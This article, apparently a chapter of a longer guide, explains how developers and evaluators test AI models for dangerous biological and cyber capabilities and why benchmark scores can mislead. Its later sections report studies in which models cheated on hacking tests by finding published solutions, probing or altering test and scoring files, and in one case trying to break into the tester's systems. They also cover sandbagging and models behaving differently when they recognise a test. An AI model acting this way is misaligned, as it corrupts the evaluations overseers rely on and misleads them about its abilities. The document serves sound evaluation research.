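| Decision | Add safeguards before release | The safeguards are strong enough and arrive in time |

For models that already exist, Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions: that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. They consider a proxy valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the proxy must also fail the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy does little to show that the model can't do it.

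They think developers may be able to defend these assumptions when the danger comes from a human attacker. Testers can consult people who understand such attackers, and they can give themselves advantages that an ordinary user lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to defend when the danger comes from the model acting by itself. It might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or it might be *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test).

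Developers also want a warning before a model becomes dangerous, so they use *precursor tests*, which measure a simpler skill that they think a model must learn before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated software. A precursor test gives useful warning only if the simpler skill is necessary and appears early enough for someone to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show this, because both skills might emerge together from a third factor.

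They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that development stop wherever the justification is inadequate. They also say developers can't yet justify several of these assumptions, so applying the rule strictly would mean stopping a great deal of work. The proposal to publish the assumptions is useful even to someone who disagrees that development should stop.

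### Four kinds of proxy test

Question sets, or benchmarks, are the cheapest proxy tests and usually the furthest from the target. Their great advantage is that anyone can compare the scores of different models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological risk tests that developers had reported in their latest documents as of June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, though these percentages don't show how much weight each company gave to benchmarks. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Ho and Berg also examined, had apparently published no information on whether they ran such tests.

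Some question sets involve tasks very unlike anything an attacker would do. In part of the LAB-Bench benchmark, for instance, the model must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

In agent tasks, the model does a piece of work using software tools. In one task from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance. SecureBio also tests whether a model can get DNA orders past the screening meant to catch dangerous sequences.

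A newer agent task simulates laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes, with no further human guidance. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

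In cybersecurity, agent tasks can come much closer to measuring the dangerous capability itself, because testers can attack their own copy of a program without harming anyone. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. GPT-6 Astra got full marks. The test leaves out some of a real browser's defences, and the flaws are already public, so OpenAI also had people test the model against well-protected browsers and operating systems.

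In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Unlike a fixed set of questions, they can follow up a promising answer. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with little specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model did poorly with such prompts and struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. That is reassuring, but it is the opinion of two people about one way of using the model.

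Uplift studies come closest to measuring the risk of misuse. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it, so these studies test people as well as the model. The task can still differ from real misuse. In Anthropic's study for its Claude Opus 4 model, people worked on acquiring a biological weapon, but only in text. People with just the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't explain the scale.

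When Ho and Berg wrote, no developer had reported an uplift study with real laboratory work, although a laboratory trial took place in 2025. Ho and Berg expected even such trials to leave some doubt. The results may overstate what an attacker could do from scratch if researchers supply the equipment, or understate it if the trial is much shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined.

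### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has become something like a shared standard for question sets. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Its writers aimed to test practical knowledge that virologists learn in the laboratory and that is hard to find online, and other experts reviewed the questions.

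In this format, which SecureBio calls multiple-response, the model must select all the correct statements and no others. With five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities.

Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than the other common biology benchmarks. Of the three most common, it was also the only one that models had not largely mastered by June 2025, though they already scored higher than the experts on it. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, at 48% on VCT.

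Scores have continued to rise in 2026, though not steeply. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had recorded until then. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in tests published in December, and about the same on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder. SecureBio now puts the expert average at 21.6%. The models' percentages exclude questions they refused to answer, so they estimate what a model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of SecureBio's other question sets, which cover molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

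A model that scores nearly three times as high as virologists on VCT is not three times as good at virology, because virologists can also do the experiments, which VCT doesn't measure. It also doesn't measure whether an amateur could follow the model's advice. But it is now hard to argue that models lack the practical knowledge VCT tests.

### Thresholds and frameworks

Developers publish frameworks that define which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, based on what somebody could do with the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In June 2025 the technology site BGR quoted OpenAI's definition of High in biology: a model could give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. Anthropic applies a similar pair of thresholds to its newest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude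 Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means that a model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The original 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" and provided for early warning tests designed to flag a model before it reaches one.

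None of these definitions includes a test score, so OpenAI gives most of its biology tests an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have the capability. The table shows the thresholds and the model's results for seven tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Test | What the model does | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For High** | | | |
| ProtocolQA | Troubleshoots published laboratory procedures | 54% | 45% |
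| Tacit knowledge | Answers questions that depend on hands-on experience | 80% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finds errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 63% |
| **For Critical** | | | |
| Viral shells | Predicts which altered virus shells will package properly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Protein function | Predicts how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | Predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
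| Virus evolution | Predicts mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, and in their hosts' DNA | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The thresholds for High are based on the scores of people who took the same tests. For ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used a score that only one expert in five exceeded. When OpenAI scores the model for High, it counts every refusal as a correct answer, which protects against underestimating the model. This makes a large difference on the tacit knowledge test, where the model scores 63% without the adjustment, well below the threshold.

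For the Critical thresholds, OpenAI had no obvious group of people to compare the model with. It based them largely on internal discussion and the opinions of outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed for three of the tests. OpenAI describes most of the thresholds as difficult to set, and they are best read as informed guesses about where concern should begin.

OpenAI does not appear to treat any one threshold as decisive. GPT-6 Astra fell short on ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted as correct, yet OpenAI put both the model's predecessor and its successor at the High level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. So a model's classification can change because a company has revised its thresholds, even if the model and its scores stay the same.

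### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer can use a proxy test to *rule out* a capability, taking a low score to mean it is absent, or to *rule in* a capability, taking a high score to mean it is present. A test can be good for one purpose and poor for the other, because ruling out requires high sensitivity (nearly every model with the capability scores high), while ruling in requires high specificity (few models without it score high).

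Most question sets are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Suppose that 95% of models with the capability would beat the experts on some benchmark, but so would 60% of models without it. Before the test, a developer puts the chance that its model has the capability at 20%. That chance falls to 3% if the model does worse than the experts, but rises only to 28% if it does better. The likelihood ratio for a high score is less than 1.6, compared with 90 for a positive result on the pregnancy test described earlier. This benchmark example is invented, but Ho and Berg similarly regard a poor score on real benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, and a good score as highly ambiguous.

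Early safety arguments therefore relied mostly on low scores. In early 2023, models were mostly below the expert baseline on the biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model that couldn't answer the questions couldn't do the harder work either. Weak elicitation could undermine that argument, but the low scores did support it. By mid-2025, models had clearly passed the experts on most of these benchmarks. Developers could no longer use them to rule out the dangerous capability, and the high scores weren't strong enough evidence to show that models had it.

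Anthropic responded by adding safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic didn't assert that the model had this capability, but said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, although they didn't find strong evidence that models could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

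OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent that July. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for High anyway. It then treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too, and in 2026 it still described itself as "treating" GPT-5.6 as High. By November its language was firmer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology. Anthropic was similarly direct in judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

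If a capability is absent, precautionary safeguards against it inconvenience legitimate researchers without reducing any risk. Anthropic tries to limit this by releasing one model in two forms, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces another such pair. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

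Developers still try to rule out dangerous capabilities, but now at a more advanced level. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". OpenAI uses its harder biology tests the same way. It argues that low performance on the protein test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities", because predicting the effects of single mutations is a more constrained task than designing something new.

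That argument is sensible, but it doesn't meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition. OpenAI says good predictions could reduce trial and error in protein engineering, which suggests that someone with a good laboratory could make up for poor predictions by running more experiments. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models have reached Critical in biology but isn't confident that they haven't.

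Testing is further along in cybersecurity than in biology. In September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it ruled in a capability at the highest level of its framework. The evidence was better than in biology because testers could watch the model attack real software.

When a capability would be dangerous because the model might act by itself, showing that the model lacks it is still an important part of the safety argument. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

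Anthropic's August risk report, which covered Mythos 5 as one of its main models, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions.

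Anthropic's first claim depends on knowing the limits of what the models can do, and METR's tests in June had failed to establish those limits for Mythos 5. METR reviewed a different part of the same report in November, after Anthropic had given it much more data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

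## What raises a score when the capability is absent?

A model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without having that knowledge, much as a woman can have hCG without being pregnant. It may infer the answers from the wording of the options, have memorized them from its training data, or look them up during the test. A newer model may also score higher simply because it is better at nearly everything.

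### Answers that the options give away

WMDP-Bio is a widely used benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. The question writers probably added detail to make the right answers strictly correct and spent fewer words on the wrong ones.

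O'Brien and colleagues looked for the weak questions by giving three language models only the answer options. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the benchmark, whereas three random guessers would all be right on about 20.

Shortcuts like these raise the score that a model with no relevant knowledge can expect. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the questions on a four-option test by shortcut and guesses the rest. It will score

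30% + (70% × 25%) = 47.5%.

The usual correction for guessing treats a score of 25% as no knowledge and 100% as complete knowledge. This model's corrected score would imply that it knows 30% of the answers, when it knows none.

Removing the 405 weak questions from WMDP-Bio leaves 868. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and it scored 52.8% on the full benchmark, 73.3% on the weak questions and 43.2% on the other 868. The correction for guessing suggests that the model answered 37% of the full benchmark without guessing, but only 24% of the 868.

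Some of the 405 questions do measure knowledge, however. The researchers also trained versions of the model on data with text about dangerous biology filtered out. These versions scored only 49% and 57% on the weak questions, so the filtered-out text had helped the original model there too. A model that knows some biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Removing all 405 questions therefore also discards some good evidence.

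Testers can also hide the options. They show the model only the question and calculate the probability it assigns to each answer separately, so that it can't compare them. This works only for the 1,076 questions that make sense without the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, although they had scored about 34% on the 868 multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false text made the models more attuned to biological language and so better at exploiting the multiple-choice format.

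Better question design can reduce the problem. VCT, the virology test, uses a multiple-response format that makes lucky guesses rare. Shortcuts probably explain little of GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT score, since the model did about as well on the revised version.

### Answers that the model has already seen

*Contamination* means that test questions or their solutions were in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public web, where many benchmarks and discussions of them appear. A model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out.

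A test of pure knowledge uses a few hundred questions as a sample of a much larger subject. A model that has memorised the answers does know those facts, but its answers no longer represent its knowledge of the whole subject. Like a student who has seen the exam paper in advance, it may know little else.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 had explicit descriptions of what they fail to cover, such as contamination. They recommend checking for contamination, tracking each test's age, and designing questions that are hard to leak.

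Comparing a model's training cutoff with a benchmark's release date can show whether contamination is likely. Llama 3.3, one of the three models that O'Brien and colleagues tested without the questions, has training data that reportedly ends in December 2023. WMDP came out in March 2024, so it was probably not in that data, and contamination is unlikely to explain why Llama 3.3 scored 54.7%, the highest of the three. This check becomes less useful as a benchmark ages, because nearly all new models have training data from after the benchmark's release.

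Testers can also keep their questions private, as the safety-testing company Gray Swan does for the benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But outsiders then can't check the questions for shortcuts or mistakes.

A model that can search the internet during a test may find the answers there, even if the test was written after the model's training ended. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this *solution contamination*. In 2025 it searched its records of past tests, including Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. People who solve such puzzles often publish their methods. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had passed by finding a solution online, and one involving an older model, o3. Models had also found one answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare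 on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far more of this behaviour. The researchers gave 22 models web search and 23 of the Cybench puzzles. To pass, a model had to submit a secret string, usually obtained by breaking a code or attacking a practice system. A language model read the record of every attempt, a program searched the records for suspicious commands, and a human reviewer settled disputed cases.

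When the models had no instructions about cheating, they passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. In 78 of those passes, or 37%, the model looked for a published solution or probed the test's files for the answer. Excluding those 78 passes lowers the average score to 26.1%. Searching the web broke no stated rule, but a score obtained that way doesn't measure hacking ability.

The lower figure is probably too low, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, clean passes rose to 36% of attempts, or 34% with a sterner warning. So cheating probably inflated the average score by closer to six points than fifteen. The table shows how much this varied among five of the models.

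| Model | Puzzles on which it tried to cheat | All passes | Clean passes | Clean passes when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 is the most extreme case in the study, as only two of its ten passes were clean. Yet it solved nine puzzles honestly when told to, so its original score was close to its real ability. These are small numbers from single attempts, and another run might change any row by a puzzle or two.

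Telling models not to cheat takes almost no effort, but eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating after the stern warning. They searched the web less and probed the test's own files more. Kouremetis and colleagues consider it more reliable to cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and use unpublished puzzles.

The way testers count cheated attempts can greatly change a model's score. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheated attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more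 than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in hacking tests at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models in the study. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. Asking the models afterwards was a poor way to detect cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

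AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability result, to check that cheating hasn't inflated it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that all testers should do something similar. They define log analysis as systematically examining what an agent received, did and submitted. In existing records, they found agents copying answers from published benchmark data, reading a later version of a program to see how somebody had fixed it, and altering the code that scored them.

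They also recommend checking how often the cheating occurred in successful attempts, because cheating in failed attempts does not raise the score. In Kouremetis and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 12 puzzles and gained one pass from it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cheat on four and passed all four.

Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer service benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they left those tasks out, the average share of tasks that agents could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The AI systems that helped them read the logs flagged too many tasks as faulty (35 for one system and 33 for another), so a person still has to check what such systems find.

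Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often recent models cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says the test covers 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant.

These rates measure how often models cheat, not how much cheating inflates any capability score. A model may cheat and fail anyway, or cheat on a task it could have done honestly. Some of the behaviour has little to do with scores. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

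Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict what would happen elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. Others would count the shortcut as a success because finding it takes real ability. For dangerous capabilities, the strength of the evidence depends on the shortcut. Finding a published solution is weak evidence that a model could break into a system nobody has written about. But in one of AISI's tests, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A tester should not count that as a pass, but should consider it when judging whether the model can hack.

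### Scores that rise with general ability

A newer model is usually better at reading and reasoning than its predecessor and has more knowledge of most subjects. So its score on a test of dangerous biology will probably rise, even if it has gained no knowledge or skill specific to weapons.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability. That study is known for the term *safetywashing*, which means presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety. Scores on a test of dangerous knowledge can rise in the same way, which makes ordinary progress look like a new and specific danger.

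General ability differs from the other influences in this section because it may well make a model more dangerous. But a score that closely tracks general ability adds little to what a developer already knows. Suppose scores on a hazardous biology test have risen by eight points for every ten points on a general science exam. A new model gains ten points on the exam and nine on the biology test. The exam gain predicts eight of those nine points, so only one could reflect something specific to the hazard.

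A better check is to compare models with the same general ability but different exposure to dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models make this possible, because the filtering had almost no effect on their general knowledge. On the 868 questions without obvious shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above. So roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin depended on the text the researchers had removed. The rest could have come from general biology, remaining shortcuts or dangerous text the filter missed. These models were small, and the proportions may be quite different in the largest ones.

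Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to forecast uplift. They would fit an equation to models that researchers have already tested with people, then apply it to new models and repeat the human trials mainly when the forecast is worrying. This could save months. But if scores on all the benchmarks rise together, the equation can't show which benchmarks matter for the hazard, and its forecast could be badly wrong for a model that is unusually good at biology and ordinary at everything else.

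General ability can still be useful evidence when a direct measurement fails. After cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model probably wasn't far ahead of competing models.

### What a false alarm costs

All these influences make a model look more dangerous than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such a false alarm is less serious than overlooking a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold. They therefore recommend uplift studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect that would matter for safety. They are right about which error is worse, but false alarms also do harm, and some of them reduce safety.

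The most obvious harm from a falsely high score is needless restriction. It hampers legitimate researchers, and a developer may withhold a model whose inner workings outside scientists could have studied. Checking suspicious results also takes time. AISI reports that cheating slows its work and can, at worst, make a result unusable.

An inflated score can also make a useful safeguard look like a failure. The more heavily filtered of O'Brien and colleagues' models scored 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that filtering leaves a good deal of dangerous knowledge in place, and stop filtering.

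Inflated scores do harm even when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance that a model has the capability is above about 5%. In the invented example from the previous section, that chance was 20% before the test, 28% after a high score and 3% after a low one. The developer would add safeguards without the test and after a high score, so only a low score could change the decision. If shortcuts and cheating give nearly all harmless models high scores, few of them will get the low score that would let the developer skip the safeguards.

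People also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose a company tests 40 models over several years and two of them have the dangerous capability. If the test flags 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, as in the same example, it will produce about 25 alarms, of which two are real. If better questions and careful reading of the logs reduce the 60% to 10%, it will produce about six alarms, and two will still be real. Managers who have delayed twenty releases because of false alarms may well approve the next flagged model, which could be one of the two dangerous ones.

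## What keeps a score low when the capability is present, and how much does a low score prove?

Unlike a false alarm, a missed capability gives a developer no reason to investigate further. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that safeguards blocked the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that readers of developers' reports may be unable to tell which explanation applies.

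### Too few tokens, attempts or tools

Testers usually limit how many *tokens* (word fragments read or written) a model can use on a task. This keeps tests affordable but can hide a great deal of ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the current frontier, that length is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. For one recent model, changing only the limit raised it from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

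AISI found that models need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's tests, an attack on a practice network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit underestimates the newest models most.

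A criminal could easily afford these larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Testers bear most of the expense because they must run many tasks several times, while an attacker may need only one success.

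Testers can check whether the limit is lowering a model's score by raising the limit and seeing whether the score rises. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Extra tokens don't always raise scores much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks and a medical one, the gain over the largest budgets in common use was about one point or less.

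Running out of tokens doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking puzzles it failed. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, apparently because the model was using its tokens unproductively. But doubling is a much smaller change than AISI's twentyfold increase, so a much larger budget might still have helped.

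A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't. A hacker learns almost at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a virus may wait weeks to find out. Counting any correct answer can also overstate how useful a model is, since a user may not know which of its answers to believe. Scores on most of the benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

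A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and instructions and manages its memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

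Sometimes a model scores low because it lacks ordinary help from a person. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. It did better with a real robot than in simulation. In the laboratory, an assistant loaded the model's code and passed back any error messages, and all three experiments succeeded. In simulation, the model had software for checking its code, but the researchers suspect the model didn't always use it thoroughly. A real user would presumably pass on error messages too, so the simulated score was probably less realistic.

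### Refusals

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of hacking agents, nevertheless counts refused attempts at Cybench puzzles as failures. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but misleading for measuring what the model can do, because a determined user may find a way around the refusal.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 30% if the testers count refusals as failures, 50% if they leave refusals out, and 70% if they count refusals as correct, as OpenAI does when testing for its High threshold in biology. If the model had answered all 100 questions, it would have scored between 30% and 70%, but the testers can't tell where in that range from these results.

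Leaving refusals out of the score assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, point out that a model could raise its score by refusing the tasks it would probably fail. They saw no sign of this in the models they tested, but they warn that the models that refuse most have scores based on the fewest and least comparable tasks.

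One benchmark consists of 100 tasks in analysing genetic data to detect outbreaks. This is defensive work, yet Anthropic's models refused 18% to 31% of the tasks. OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% in one harness and only 8% to 9% of the same tasks in another, so a refusal rate depends on more than the model. Some refusals come from a provider's filter, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts these separately from the model's own.

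Refusals can remove the strongest models from a comparison. One ABC-Bench task tests whether a model could get DNA orders past safety screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, so Liu and colleagues have no evidence of how well those models could do it. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a version without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active during each test, so that readers can tell whether safeguards might explain a low score.

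### Tasks that depend on one unusual idea

The models that attempted the screening task did worse on it than on the other two tasks in ABC-Bench. Those two have well-documented procedures, while the screening task has no published method. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are weaker at making conceptual leaps than at applying established methods. That is plausible, but the refusals leave large gaps in the evidence.

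When a task depends on a single idea, a score of zero can hide how close a model is to succeeding. Suppose a task has five routine steps, each of which a model completes 90% of the time, and also needs an insight that the model has only 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is

0.9⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 3%.

Ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of all failing, in which case the testers would record a score of zero. But if an expert supplied the missing idea, the model's chance of success would rise to 59%. Even without an expert, someone who ran 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, though they would still need to recognise it.

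An agent that knows how to approach a task can still fail it because of one wrong setting. Bhasin and colleagues found that agents nearly always chose suitable software but then made mistakes in using it, such as picking the wrong reference data or cut-off. Because the benchmark scores only the final answer, an agent with one bad setting gets the same zero as an agent that had no idea where to start, even though an expert user might fix the first agent's mistake in minutes.

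### Models that recognise a test

A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most advanced models can often tell, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that this ability grows with model size. A more dangerous model might therefore score lower than a less dangerous one. In the hook effect, the signal can also fall as the quantity being measured rises, but through chemistry rather than by choice.

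The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall. However, it reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right response, but it still carried out the instruction.

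Other researchers have added or removed test-related remarks in a model's reasoning to see what changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which this changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

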